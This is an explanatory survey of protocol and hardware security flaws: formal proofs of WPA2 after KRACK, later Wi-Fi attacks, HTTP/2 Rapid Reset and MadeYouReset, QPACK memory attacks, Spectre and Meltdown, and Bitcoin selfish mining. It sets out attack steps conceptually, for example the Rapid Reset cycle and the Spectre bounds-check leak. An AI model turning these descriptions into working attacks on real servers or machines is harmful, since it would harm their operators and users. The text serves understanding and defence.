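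Green also blamed the way the standard was written and published. The original document had no formal description of the handshake's states, so programmers had to piece the behaviour together from scattered pseudocode. Researchers had to wait six months after publication to get the standard for free, and by then manufacturers might have built it into their hardware. Internet standards such as TLS are free from the start, which probably helps explain why academics have analysed them so much more.

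### Proving the repaired design

Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally that their first countermeasure would work, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found ways to bypass both countermeasures. One bypass used a power-saving mode in which a client sleeps through changes of the broadcast key and receives the current key when it wakes up. This gave attackers another way to make the client install an old key.

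Cremers and colleagues therefore modelled these mechanisms together. Their model has seven kinds of state machine, for the four-message handshake, changes of the broadcast key and sleep mode. It also has a queue for outgoing messages, because a device may prepare a message under one key and send it under another. To represent the danger of nonce reuse, they added a rule that gives the attacker the key once they have seen two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce. Real attackers gain less from nonce reuse, so a proof against this attacker also covers weaker ones.

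Cremers and colleagues proved that, with two patches, the keys in the model stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. Without the patches, the model is vulnerable to KRACK. The first patch forbids a client from resetting the nonce of an already installed key. The second makes the client delete the broadcast key before sleeping. The proof has about 70 lemmas, and Tamarin checked most of them automatically in around two hours on an eight-core computer. Almost all of that time was spent showing that neither side reuses a nonce, which earlier proofs had assumed.

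Cremers and colleagues neither proved nor disproved that an attacker could make a client reinstall a broadcast key and then accept old broadcasts again. They also excluded programming errors such as Kr00k, a flaw that made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after a client had disconnected. Attackers can still record a handshake and test password guesses against it, which WPA2's design makes unavoidable.

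### Flaws in the rest of Wi-Fi

The 2020 analysis also excluded the wider design of Wi-Fi, where the next flaws appeared. In 2021, Vanhoef published a set of attacks called FragAttacks, three of which exploited flaws in the standard itself. In one, the attacker flips a bit in a packet's header that indicates whether the packet contains several smaller ones. Wi-Fi's encryption did not normally authenticate this bit, so the receiver accepts the change, splits ordinary data at the wrong places, and may treat part of it as a packet of the attacker's choosing. The standard's designers had noticed the unprotected bit in 2007, but products based on a draft were already on sale, so they made protecting it optional. None of the devices Vanhoef tested supported the protection.

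Another flaw resembled the triple handshake. In 2024, Héloïse Gollier and Vanhoef showed that some Wi-Fi login methods do not include the network's name when they derive keys. An attacker can make a device join one network while it displays the name of another, if both accept the same credentials. A home network with WPA2 is safe from this because its key depends on both the password and the name. One mode of its successor, WPA3, can be vulnerable.

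The proof's guarantees also depend on who it assumes is honest. Cremers and colleagues proved that the broadcast key stays secret only if the attacker has not compromised any client on the network, since every client has that key. Operators of public networks cannot assume this, so many access points have client isolation, a feature meant to stop clients from attacking one another. In 2026, Xin'an Zhou and colleagues, including Vanhoef, presented AirSnitch, a set of attacks that bypass client isolation, in some cases by misusing the shared broadcast key. Every router they tested was vulnerable to at least one of the attacks. The Wi-Fi standard does not define client isolation, so there was no agreed security goal to prove.

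### Keeping a proof up to date

A completed proof rules out every attack available to the modelled attacker, over any number of connections and against any program that behaves as the model does. Adding more implementations can't give that assurance. But it covers only the mechanisms, roles and goals in the model, and a new feature can invalidate it. For example, the Terrapin attack on SSH became possible only when developers added new encryption modes.

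The TLS working group now has a panel of specialists to advise on whether a proposed change needs fresh formal analysis. Few experts can do this analysis, and it takes them a long time, although AI systems have begun to help build models from specifications. Formal analysis is most valuable before deployment, when a failed proof only means revising the draft. For a protocol already in use, a proof's assumptions are a good place to look for the next attack. Cremers and colleagues published six assumptions for WPA2, including that a client remembers only the latest broadcast key. Settling the question they left open about old broadcasts might require dropping that assumption.

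## Why can ordinary HTTP/2 features be used to overload any server?

An attacker can overload a server by using a protocol's normal features, without reading or forging any messages. This is a denial-of-service attack, or a distributed one (DDoS) if the traffic comes from many machines. In August 2023, attackers launched the largest such attacks then on record by requesting web pages over HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, and immediately cancelling the requests.

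### Streams and the limit on them

A web page can need dozens of files. In the older HTTP/1.1, a connection carries one complete message after another, so browsers open up to six connections to each site. HTTP/2 splits messages into pieces called frames and labels each one with a stream number. Frames with the same number form a stream, which carries one request and its response. Many streams can share a connection, and the server can answer their requests in any order.

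A client opens a stream by sending its request in a HEADERS frame. The server announces how many streams may be open at once and must reject any beyond that. According to Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023), the standard recommends a limit of at least 100.

Either side can end a stream early with a reset frame, RST_STREAM. A browser might do this when someone scrolls past images that haven't loaded yet. Once a stream is closed, it no longer counts towards the limit on concurrent streams, and the client can open another without waiting for confirmation. Akamai's *A Coordinated Response to MadeYouReset HTTP/2 Protocol Attacks* explains that the client doesn't need to wait because the connection delivers everything in order, so the server always receives the cancellation before the new request.

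### Rapid Reset

The 2023 attack, called Rapid Reset, works like this on a server with a limit of 100:

1. The client sends 100 requests, which fills the limit.
2. The server starts work on them, often by passing them to other machines.
3. The client cancels all 100. The number of open streams drops to zero.
4. The client sends 100 more requests and cancels those too.
5. The server is still processing or cleaning up the first batch when the next ones arrive, and the backlog grows.

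HTTP/2 lets a server limit how many streams a client has open, but the server needs to limit unfinished work. Limiting open streams normally limits unfinished work too, because a stream stays open until the server has answered. Cancelling a request closes its stream at once, but the server may keep working on the request for some time.

Lowering the limit on concurrent streams doesn't help, because the client can cancel and replace streams just as quickly under any limit. In a Cloudflare test, a server with a limit of 100 received 525 requests in a single packet and never detected a violation.

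### What each side pays

After the first request in that test, compression reduced the headers of each request to 9 bytes. Every frame also has a 9-byte label, and a reset contains a 4-byte error code, so a request and its cancellation take 31 bytes. A client that can upload 10 megabits a second could send about 40,000 cancelled requests a second, ignoring the small overhead of the underlying connection.

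Suppose each request uses a millisecond of the server's processor time before the server can stop working on it. For comparison, consider a client that keeps 100 streams open and waits a tenth of a second for each 50-kilobyte page, with each request also using a millisecond of processor time.

| | Waits for pages | Cancels at once |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Client's upload (megabits per second) | 0.14 | 10 |
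| Client's download (megabits per second) | 400 | almost none |
| Server processor cores kept busy | 1 | 40 |

An attacker uploads slightly more data for a cancelled request than for an ordinary one, but gains by not having to wait for pages or download them. A server wastes less effort if it can abandon cancelled requests faster.

### The attacks of August 2023

Google measured a peak of 398 million requests a second, compared with 46 million in the largest attack it had recorded the year before. Kiner and April (2023), in *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date*, note that this two-minute attack produced more requests than Wikipedia had article views in all of September. Cloudflare measured 201 million requests a second, and Amazon measured 155 million in an attack that AWSInsider (2023) dates to 28–29 August.

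The attack on Cloudflare used only about 20,000 machines, so each machine sent roughly 10,000 requests a second. At 31 bytes per request, that requires 2.5 megabits a second of upload bandwidth, which many home connections have.

All three companies kept most of their services running. At Cloudflare, about 1% of requests failed during the first wave, peaking at 12% for a few seconds. The machines that decrypted incoming traffic had to pass every request to a second set of machines before anything could block it, and the link between them filled up.

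Attackers knew about this flaw before vendors did, unlike the 2008 DNS flaw, which vendors had fixed before attackers knew about it. Google shared what it learned with other cloud companies and HTTP/2 software maintainers during the attacks. The three companies also told server vendors privately how the attack worked. They published the details together on 10 October, 46 days after Cloudflare first noticed the attacks. Secrecy could not stop the original attackers, but it made the method harder for others to copy while vendors prepared patches.

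### Servers that already limited the work

Cloudflare wrote that any vendor with an HTTP/2 implementation would be subject to the attack. Several HTTP/2 developers disagreed. Tarreau (2023), who develops the HAProxy load balancer, pointed out that he had described this exact method on the standards group's mailing list in 2019. Its developers had discovered the problem by accident when one copy of HAProxy with short timeouts sent long series of requests and cancellations to a slower copy behind it.

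HAProxy counts a stream until the application has finished with it, even if the client has cancelled. After 100 requests and 100 cancellations, it stops at the 101st request until some of the earlier work is done. The nginx web server also counts requests still active in the application. Dounin (2023), one of its developers, acknowledged that this "does not match HTTP/2 specification", because a client that cancels a request and immediately sends another may be refused. But counting requests this way meant that attackers could not bypass nginx's limit.

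Such a limit was not always enough. Oku (2023), a developer of the h2o server, explained that h2o also limited the requests it processed at once, but cancelled requests could get past the limit. When h2o passed traffic to an older server, an attack made h2o open and close huge numbers of connections.

### MadeYouReset

Many vendors responded to Rapid Reset by limiting how many cancellations a client could send. In August 2025, Gal Bar Nahum, Anat Bremler-Barr and Yaniv Harel of Tel Aviv University published a way around this, called MadeYouReset. The client makes the server cancel instead:

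1. The client sends a valid request, and the server starts work.
2. The client sends an invalid message on the same stream, such as more data after the end of the request.
3. The standard requires the server to treat this as an error and reset the stream.
4. The stream is now closed, so the client can open another, while work on the first request continues.

The client never sends a reset, so a limit on client resets has no effect. Varnish Cache's *VSV00017 Varnish HTTP/2 Made You Reset Attack* (2025) reports that the new attack bypassed the reset rate limit that Varnish's developers had added in 2023.

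Other fixes from 2023 did stop the new attack. A Go developer told CERT/CC that Go's web server limits how many requests it handles at once and how many can wait, so it makes no difference which side resets a stream. Envoy's fix for Rapid Reset also worked. *MadeYouReset* (Forster, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cloudflare's systems were not vulnerable either. In its account of Rapid Reset, Cloudflare had already described a defence from 2019 that counts the server's resets on each connection and closes the connection if there are too many.

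The affected products included Apache Tomcat, Netty, Varnish and Fastly's version of h2o. The researchers had told vendors months earlier, and Akamai knew of no real attacks. Varnish's developers could have anticipated the problem, because a November 2023 proposal to change HTTP/2 had described server resets as a second route to the same attack.

### QPACK and headers that expand in memory

HTTP/3, the newest version, limits new streams differently, which makes Rapid Reset much harder. But it kept header compression, which is another opportunity for denial of service. IETF's *RFC 9204* describes HTTP/3's compression scheme, QPACK, as a redesign of HTTP/2's HPACK. Both schemes let a client store a header and later refer to it with a short code.

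In October 2026, the security firm FoxIO reported that seven of the ten HTTP/3 implementations it tested did not properly limit the memory used by unpacked headers. The Hacker News' *New QPACK Flaws Can Crash HTTP/3 Servers* (2026) explains that these implementations limited only the compressed data or checked the unpacked size too late. An attacker could store one header of about 4 kilobytes and refer to it thousands of times, using one byte each time. If the server makes a full copy for every reference, it uses about 4,000 times as much memory as the data it received. FoxIO measured a ratio of about that size on Bun, a system for running JavaScript, and a ratio of about 17 with a simpler method on the quic-go library.

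Fixes were available for quic-go, Cloudflare's quiche, lsquic and the network analyser Wireshark. Bun and the libraries h3 (written in Rust) and aioquic were still unpatched on 22 October 2026. Bun's HTTP/3 server runs on lsquic, so the seven mistakes were not all independent. Microsoft's IIS, Envoy, nghttp3 and Google's quiche were not affected because they check the unpacked size while decoding.

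Even that check can measure the wrong thing. In the HTTP/2 Bomb, another attack from 2026, a client stores a nearly empty header and refers to it repeatedly. Calif explains that servers already limited the total size of decoded headers, but these headers add almost nothing to that total. Instead, the records that the server creates for each header fill its memory. The client then refuses to accept any response data, which stops the server from freeing the memory. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex found the attack by combining two known techniques, and that one client could hold 32 gigabytes of memory on Apache or Envoy in about 20 seconds. CyberInsider reported that IIS and Envoy, which the QPACK flaws had not affected, had no fix when Calif disclosed the attack.

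### Are these flaws in the standard?

Rapid Reset is arguably a specification-level flaw. Every message in the attack is legal, and the standard excludes cancelled streams from the only limit it provides on simultaneous requests. Martin Thomson, an editor of the HTTP/2 standard, and Pardue wrote in *Using HTTP/3 Stream Limits in HTTP/2* (2023) that the protocol had no remedy for this. Many separately written programs also failed in the same way.

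However, the standard lets servers defend themselves. The IETF, which publishes Internet standards, lists ways to abuse HTTP/2 and says programs SHOULD track and limit use of the features involved. A server may close a connection at any time, and it may treat an error on one stream as an error on the whole connection, which would end a MadeYouReset attack at the first invalid message. The IETF's HTTP Working Group told CERT/CC that MadeYouReset was an implementation issue, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-8671* likewise calls it "not a protocol bug".

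Rapid Reset is best described as a permitted flaw, since a more cautious server could avoid it and still conform. HAProxy just makes the client wait, so it does not need to depart from the standard's way of counting, as Nginx's method does. It is less clear whether the attack passes the strict test in the A2A study, which excludes anything an existing rule already prevents. A recommendation to set limits might count as such a rule, but it includes no numbers, and Thomson and Pardue point out that the list of abuses did not mention clients cancelling their own requests.

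It is harder to blame the standard for MadeYouReset. The list did mention invalid requests that provoke resets, but only as a way to make a server queue too many outgoing frames. By 2025, vendors had also experienced Rapid Reset. The QPACK flaws are mostly implementation flaws, because the affected programs applied a necessary limit to the wrong data or too late. Several teams made the same mistake, as happened with FREAK.

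Fielding (2023), who helped write the original HTTP standards, objected to giving Rapid Reset a single vulnerability number for the whole protocol, because people were asking open-source projects to fix a flaw that some of those projects had never had. His objection is fair, but without a shared warning, users of the vulnerable servers might have waited longer for a patch.

### Adding limits or changing the standard

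Limits inside a server work immediately and against every client, so each operator can add them alone, but the right values are hard to choose. During the 2023 attacks, Cloudflare lowered its stream limit to 64. Until they learn a server's limit, many browsers assume they can open 100 streams, so on a page full of images, 36 requests were over the limit. Cloudflare's servers reset those requests, counted the resets as misbehaviour and closed the connection, so the page failed to load. Cloudflare then raised the limit to 100.

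Dounin describes a more generous rule that nginx added in October 2023. It lets a client send up to twice the normal number of requests in one burst, because someone on a poor connection might abandon one large page and open another. Fielding argued that no standard could choose such numbers for every server and wanted the working group to publish better advice instead. Pardue replied that if servers rely on private limits, the official limit is "almost as impotent" as HTTP/2's limit on header size, which is only advisory.

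Thomson and Pardue's proposal would have brought HTTP/3's approach to HTTP/2. Under that approach, the server sets the highest stream number the client may use. Cancelling a stream does not raise this limit, so a client that reaches it must wait for the server to raise it. A busy server can delay doing so until it has caught up.

But an attacker could pretend to be an old client that did not support the new rule. Tarreau suggested giving such clients a much lower limit, which would also slow down legitimate users with old browsers. Oku warned that the new rule might not be enough even if everyone followed it. If a server took 100 microseconds to cancel 100 requests and grant 100 more, an attacker could still send a million requests a second. He preferred to limit the work inside the server.

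Another option was to lower the number of streams a client may open before it hears from the server, which is about a billion by default. In an exchange quoted by Oku (2023), Thomson called that number absurd but said changing it would require a new protocol with a new name, and he doubted this was worthwhile. The proposal he wrote with Pardue expired in May 2024 without becoming a standard. HTTP/3 has had stricter stream limits from the start, but an attacker can still choose HTTP/2 on any server that offers both.

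## How did competing processor makers come to share Spectre and Meltdown?

The flaws in DNS, TLS, Wi-Fi and HTTP/2 each affected products built to one published standard. In January 2018, researchers announced two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, in processors from competing companies that keep much of their design work secret. Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors. Spectre affected processors from Intel and AMD as well as chips based on Arm designs, although Arm chips follow a different specification from Intel's and AMD's.

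A processor's specification is its instruction set, which lists the commands the processor accepts and the result each must produce. Intel and AMD both use the x86 instruction set, while most phones use Arm's. A program gets the same results on any processor that implements its instruction set, so makers compete largely on speed.

### Working ahead on a guess

Fetching data from main memory can take several hundred of a processor's clock cycles. To avoid most of these delays, processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and much faster memory. In out-of-order execution, a processor also runs later instructions while an earlier one waits for its data. If it reaches a branch, where the program's next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived, it predicts the outcome from past behaviour and continues, which is called speculative execution. When the value arrives, the processor keeps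 the work if the prediction was right. Otherwise it discards the work and restores its registers, the small stores that hold the values in use.

When the processor discards work it did on a wrong guess, the data it fetched stays in the cache, and an attacker can detect it with a method called Flush+Reload. The attacker removes a shared memory location from the cache, lets another program run, and times a read of that location. A fast read means the other program's work brought the data back.

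### Spectre and the bounds check

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed how to make another program leak its secrets this way. Their main example is two lines of correct code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The first line is a bounds check, which stops anyone from using a large x to read past the end of array1. Suppose the attacker can choose x and read array2, and wants a byte that holds the letter T, which computers store as 84.

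1. The attacker calls the code repeatedly with valid values of x, so the processor learns to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker removes array1_size and array2 from the cache.
3. The attacker calls the code with an x that points far beyond array1, to the secret byte. The processor has to wait for array1_size, so it predicts that the check will pass and continues.
4. It reads the secret, 84, and then reads position 84 × 256 of array2, which brings that part of array2 into the cache.
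5. The value of array1_size arrives. The processor finds that its guess was wrong and restores its registers.
6. The attacker times a read of array2 at each of the 256 possible positions. Only number 84 is fast, so the secret is T.

Unoptimised code read about 10 kilobytes a second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a JavaScript version that read private memory from the Chrome process running it. A second form of Spectre targets indirect branches, which can jump to many destinations. The attacker trains the processor's predictor from a separate program, and the victim then speculatively jumps to a piece of its own code that leaks data.

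The attacks worked on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen, and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips that use the Arm architecture. Some tests of the second form worked on one Intel generation but not another. According to an Oracle article, Intel's and AMD's predictors are only partly alike, so the same attack does not always work on both. Diversity therefore forced attackers to adapt their code, but it did not protect any major maker of fast processors.

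### Meltdown and the permission check

Meltdown lets an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. To save time, operating systems used to keep the kernel's memory in every program's address space and mark it off limits with a permission bit. On Linux and macOS, this region included all the machine's physical memory, so a program that bypassed the permission check could read every other program's data.

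In Meltdown, the attacker's program reads a kernel address. A vulnerable processor fetches the byte while it checks the permission, and later instructions use the byte to select one of 256 locations in the attacker's own array before the processor raises an error. The processor then discards the results, but the attacker recovers the byte from the cache as in Spectre. The attacker supplies all the code, so the victim doesn't need to contain any suitable code. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) reports reading kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes a second with an error rate of 0.02%, and recovering passwords saved in Firefox.

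Lipp and colleagues could not reproduce Meltdown on AMD or Arm processors. In a simpler test, however, an instruction placed after an error still changed the cache, which showed that those processors also worked ahead past errors. Lipp and colleagues acknowledged that their attack might just have been too slow. An AMD engineer had given a more definite explanation in December 2017, telling Linux developers that AMD processors do not let an unprivileged program read privileged data, even speculatively. The engineer wanted to exempt AMD processors from a patch that would slow them down, but the message also helped outsiders work out the undisclosed flaw, and the companies announced both flaws six days early.

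Diversity did help against Meltdown. If a company had both Intel and AMD servers, the attack did not work on the AMD ones, and Linux developers left the patch switched off on AMD processors. Kocher and colleagues described the vulnerability as specific to Intel, which was slightly too narrow, because Arm soon listed one of its designs, the Cortex-A75, as vulnerable.

### What did the makers have in common?

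Spectre affected both x86 and Arm processors, so a shared instruction set cannot explain it. The manuals for both defined the result of each instruction but not how long it might take or what traces it might leave in the cache. A processor that discarded a wrong guess and restored its registers therefore met the manual's requirements.

The flaw came from an approach to speed that the whole industry had adopted. Robert Tomasulo published an algorithm for out-of-order execution in 1967, and later designers developed the idea further. Every maker faced the same slow memory and the same customers, who could easily compare speed but not leakage, so a maker that avoided speculation would probably have lost sales. Kocher and colleagues likewise blame a longstanding focus on performance. According to Lipp and colleagues, industry and researchers had known for more than 20 years that caches leaked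 information, but accepted this as a necessary evil and left cryptographic programmers to work around it. But almost everyone assumed that work the processor discarded was harmless.

RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use, is a good test of this explanation. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that processors from SiFive and T-Head are vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants, and that researchers read kernel memory on one of them at 338 bytes a second. Both companies announced these designs after Spectre became public. A third instruction set and new companies did not prevent the flaw, because the designers still used speculation to make their chips fast. Simple processors that did not speculate in this way, including those in the Raspberry Pi computers of 2018, were safe from both attacks.

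Makers did differ in less fundamental choices. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) found that T-Head's C910 lets ordinary programs flush the cache, which gives attackers options they do not have on two SiFive processors. Another leak, LoongLeak, is known only in processors from the Chinese company Loongson. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) reports that the leak exposes disk encryption keys and password hashes, and that Loongson has fixed it in its 3A6000 model.

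Spectre is a permitted flaw, since a slower processor could avoid it and still conform to the specification. It would fail the strict test used in the A2A study, because keeping discarded work secret was not a goal in any manual. Meltdown is closer to an ordinary implementation flaw. The permission bit had an obvious purpose, the makers recommended relying on it, and AMD's processors enforced it early enough to prevent the leak.

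### The repairs and their cost

Researchers had already designed the main repair for Meltdown, originally to stop programs from discovering where the kernel was in memory. As *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains, kernel page-table isolation (KPTI) removes the kernel from each program's address space, so Meltdown cannot read it. A few small regions of the kernel have to remain. The processor must now switch address tables whenever a program calls the kernel, so the programs that make the most calls slow down the most. Intel corrected the permission check itself in new chips from 2018 onwards.

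Spectre needed several repairs. To protect a bounds check, programmers can add a serialising instruction, which makes the processor wait for the result of the check before continuing. Even this repair required a change to the specification, because Intel's manual stated only that the processor would discard speculative results. Intel's engineers told Kocher and colleagues that they would revise the definition of the serialising instruction lfence to specify that it blocks speculation.

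Google engineers devised the retpoline, which replaces an indirect branch with a return instruction. The processor predicts that the return leads to a harmless loop and waits there until it has determined the real destination. Processor makers also added a control called IBRS, which restricts the prediction of indirect branches. According to slides from a 2022 Black Hat talk, AMD implemented the retpoline concept differently, and Arm used another approach. AMD's version left a gap, and in 2022 the company advised customers to use the original retpoline.

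In 2019, Claudio Canella and colleagues collected published measurements of the slowdown. The tests used different workloads, so the comparison is rough.

| Repair | Attack | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| KPTI | Meltdown | 0–2.6% |
| Retpoline | Spectre, indirect branches | 5–10% |
| IBRS | Spectre, indirect branches | 20–30% |
| Serialising instructions at branches throughout a program | Spectre, bounds check | 62–75% |

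Programmers therefore add serialising instructions only where they think an attacker could exploit the code, and they can miss places.

### Why new variants kept appearing

Kocher and colleagues warned in 2018 that attackers could use almost any observable effect of speculative work, and processors contain many hidden components besides the cache. In *Fallout*, Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) found a leak in one of these, the store buffer, which holds data on its way to memory. The leak let ordinary programs read what the kernel had just written.

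The repairs also had flaws. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) describes two problems with IBPB, a command that should make a processor discard its predictions for indirect branches. On some Intel processors, faulty microcode (the low-level code inside the chip) left some of those predictions in place. On some AMD processors, the problem was in the command's definition, and systems that used it to protect the kernel could still leak data.

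Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 exploited gaps of this kind. In VMScape, researchers at ETH Zurich found that AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake processors did not fully separate the predictions of a cloud customer's virtual machine from those of its host. Other researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker could get the kernel itself to mistrain the predictor, so separating the kernel's predictions from the attacker's program was not enough.

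In August 2026, two MIT researchers attacked Safe RET, a Linux repair for AMD processors that cleans the predictor just before the kernel executes a return instruction. They triggered an interrupt in the two-instruction gap between the cleaning and the return, and the interrupt put bad predictions back. 凤凰网's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026) reports that this let them read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second. In five of ten attempts they found the file of password hashes, after 18 minutes on average. The researchers also got past an Intel repair. *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reports that AMD issued a fix, while Intel chose to pay a bounty instead.

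Branch Target Reuse, published in September 2026, affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It targets just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) explains that when a compiler replaces the code at an address, the processor may keep its predictions about the old code. It can then speculatively jump into the middle of the new code and skip the instructions that protect it. According to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), the researchers extracted the administrator's password hash from a default Ubuntu 24.04 installation in three to five minutes.

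These attacks are slow, and the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, but that requirement offers little protection on shared computers. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that researchers used Spectre to steal a login token from another program on Cloudflare's hosting service. At 12 bits per second, stealing a 200-character token would take a little over two minutes. Cloudflare says it has mitigated the attack.

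### Writing down what a processor may leak

Kocher and colleagues argued that a lasting solution required instruction sets to state what processors may and may not reveal. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed a formal way to write such statements. As *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) puts the idea, if a program satisfies certain conditions, the hardware must not leak its secrets. For a program P and any two starting states s₁ and s₂, which may contain different secrets:

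Contract(P, s₁) = Contract(P, s₂) ⇒ Hardware(P, s₁) = Hardware(P, s₂)

Contract(P, s) is everything the contract allows an attacker to learn when program P starts in state s. Hardware(P, s) is what the attacker can actually observe, such as which data is in the cache. If two secrets look the same under the contract, they must also look the same on the chip.

Under one possible contract, an attacker may learn only which addresses a program reads when it runs strictly in order, without speculation. Suppose the bounds-check example runs twice with an x that is too large, once with the secret T and once with U. In order, the program compares x with array1_size and stops, so it reads the same addresses both times. A speculating processor brings position 84 of array2 into the cache for T and position 85 for U. This breaks the contract, so under this contract Spectre is an implementation flaw that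 the processor's maker must fix.

A looser contract could also let the attacker learn the addresses that the processor reads after a wrong guess. The two lists would then differ, so the processor would conform to the contract and the programmer would have to add a serialising instruction. Either contract makes clear who must fix the problem, which no manual did in 2018.

Testers can also check a real chip against a contract. They can generate random programs, look for pairs of inputs that the contract treats as identical, and run them on the chip to see whether the cache differs. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) tests the boundaries between programs, kernels and virtual machines. While investigating the paper's findings, AMD discovered a new group of leaks in its own processors. For open designs, researchers can instead derive a contract from an existing processor, as *Synthesis of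 Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) does, so that programmers know what the processor leaks.

Makers have adopted only parts of this. Arm, Intel and RISC-V now specify instructions or modes whose timing does not depend on the data, but these guarantees do not cover everything that happens during speculation. A contract can also leave out some leaks, such as those through power use, just as the models used in the WPA2 proofs left out some behaviour.

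### Is speculation worth keeping?

The usual objection to a strict contract is that it would slow processors too much. Lipp and colleagues considered disabling out-of-order execution and called the effect on performance "devastating". The 62–75% performance loss from serialising instructions supports their assessment, and few customers would accept such a loss to prevent attacks they have never experienced.

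But a processor can speculate and still leak less. *PerSpectron* (2026) describes several hardware designs that hide the side effects of speculative work until the processor confirms its guess. Kocher and colleagues had warned that protecting only the cache would not be enough, because the timing of speculative work can leak information in other ways. Compilers can also add protection, and *Janus* (2026) presents one such defence that uses hardware features of Arm processors.

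The speed objection is therefore much stronger against abolishing speculation than against writing a contract. A loose contract need not slow the processor, but it leaves programmers to find and protect every vulnerable piece of code. *SpecIBT* (2026) points out that Linux developers have worked on this for years, yet Spectre attacks on the kernel still sometimes succeed, and that projects with fewer resources seem to do worse.

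## Why can Bitcoin miners gain by withholding blocks?

Payment is part of the security design of Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central operator. The protocol pays miners to maintain its records, and the payments are supposed to make following the rules their best choice. In *Majority is not Enough*, Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed that a large enough group of miners could earn more by breaking the rules.

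### Mining and the longest-chain rule

Bitcoin records transactions in a public series of blocks, called the blockchain, in which each block refers to the one before it. To add a block, a miner must solve a puzzle by trial and error, which takes a great deal of computing. The successful miner receives new bitcoins and the fees users paid for the block's transactions. After every 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that miners together add a block every ten minutes on average.

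Sometimes two miners each find a block at almost the same time, and the chain splits into two branches. Under the longest-chain rule, miners build on the longest branch they know of, or on the one they heard of first if there is a tie. Eventually one branch becomes longer and everyone adopts it. Blocks on the other branch become orphans, which earn nothing. News of a block spreads in seconds, so accidental splits were rare in 2013, occurring about once every 60 blocks.

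A miner working alone at home might wait years for a block, so most miners join pools, which divide the rewards according to the computing power each member contributes. People had long believed that a pool with 30% of the power would earn 30% of the rewards, and that no group with less than half could earn more by cheating. If that were true, moving to a bigger pool would not raise a miner's average income, and no pool would attract enough members to control the currency.

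That belief depends on miners publishing each block as soon as they find it. The protocol requires this, but nobody can enforce it, because nobody else can see when a miner found a block. The flaw is in the incentives, so it would remain even if the software had no bugs. A cheating pool exploits the rule that an honest miner's program abandons its own block when a longer chain appears. Independently written programs would not help, because they would all follow that rule.

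### Selfish mining, state by state

In Eyal and Sirer's selfish mining strategy, a pool keeps its new blocks secret and mines on top of them, while everyone else works on a public chain that may prove worthless. The pool's next move depends on its lead, which is how many blocks its secret chain is ahead of the public one.

- With no lead, the pool mines on the public chain. If another miner finds the next block, the pool accepts it. If the pool finds it, the pool keeps it secret and has a lead of one.
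- With a lead of one, the pool keeps mining in secret. Finding another block increases its lead to two. If someone else finds a block first, the pool immediately publishes its own, which creates a tie.
- In a tie, the pool mines on its own block and the other miners build on whichever block reached them first. If the pool finds the next block, it collects two rewards. If another miner finds it on top of the pool's block, each earns one. If another miner finds it on top of the rival block, the pool gets nothing.
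- With a lead of two, the pool publishes both blocks as soon as another miner finds one. The pool's chain is one block longer, so everyone switches to it. The pool collects two rewards and the other miner's block becomes an orphan.
- With a lead of three or more, the pool publishes one block each time another miner finds one. The other miners are faster overall, so the lead eventually shrinks to two.

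The pool risks losing a secret block only when it is exactly one block ahead. Once it is two ahead, the other miners are wasting their work.

### What the pool earns

Let α be the pool's share of all computing power, and let γ be the share of the other miners, by computing power, who build on the pool's block in a tie. Eyal and Sirer calculated how often the pool is in each state and what it earns there. Its long-run share of the rewards is:

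R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

For a pool with less than half the power, R is greater than α when:

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ)

If none of the other miners build on the pool's block (γ = 0), the pool needs more than 1/3 of the mining power to profit from withholding blocks. If half of them do (γ = 1/2), it needs more than 1/4. If they all do (γ = 1), the threshold is 0, because the pool never loses a block.

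For a pool with α = 0.4 and γ = 0, the formula gives 0.1664/0.344, or about 48%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 blocks on average.

| | Blocks found | Blocks that stay in the chain | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish pool | 400 | 341 | 48.4% |
| Other miners | 600 | 364 | 51.6% |

The pool loses 59 blocks, but the other miners lose 236. Each pool member gets about 21% more than a fair share, which gives other miners a reason to join. Eyal and Sirer feared that such a pool would grow until it had a majority and could decide which transactions to allow.

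They also argued that even a small pool could profit by pushing γ close to 1. The pool would connect many non-mining machines to the network. These machines would spread the pool's blocks quickly and ignore competing ones.

### Changing how miners break ties

Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between equally long branches, instead of building on the one they heard of first. This would set γ to 1/2 and the threshold to 1/4, however well connected the pool was. Miners could adopt the change one at a time, and each one that did would make the attack a little harder. But some pools already had more than a quarter of the mining power, and at times more than a third.

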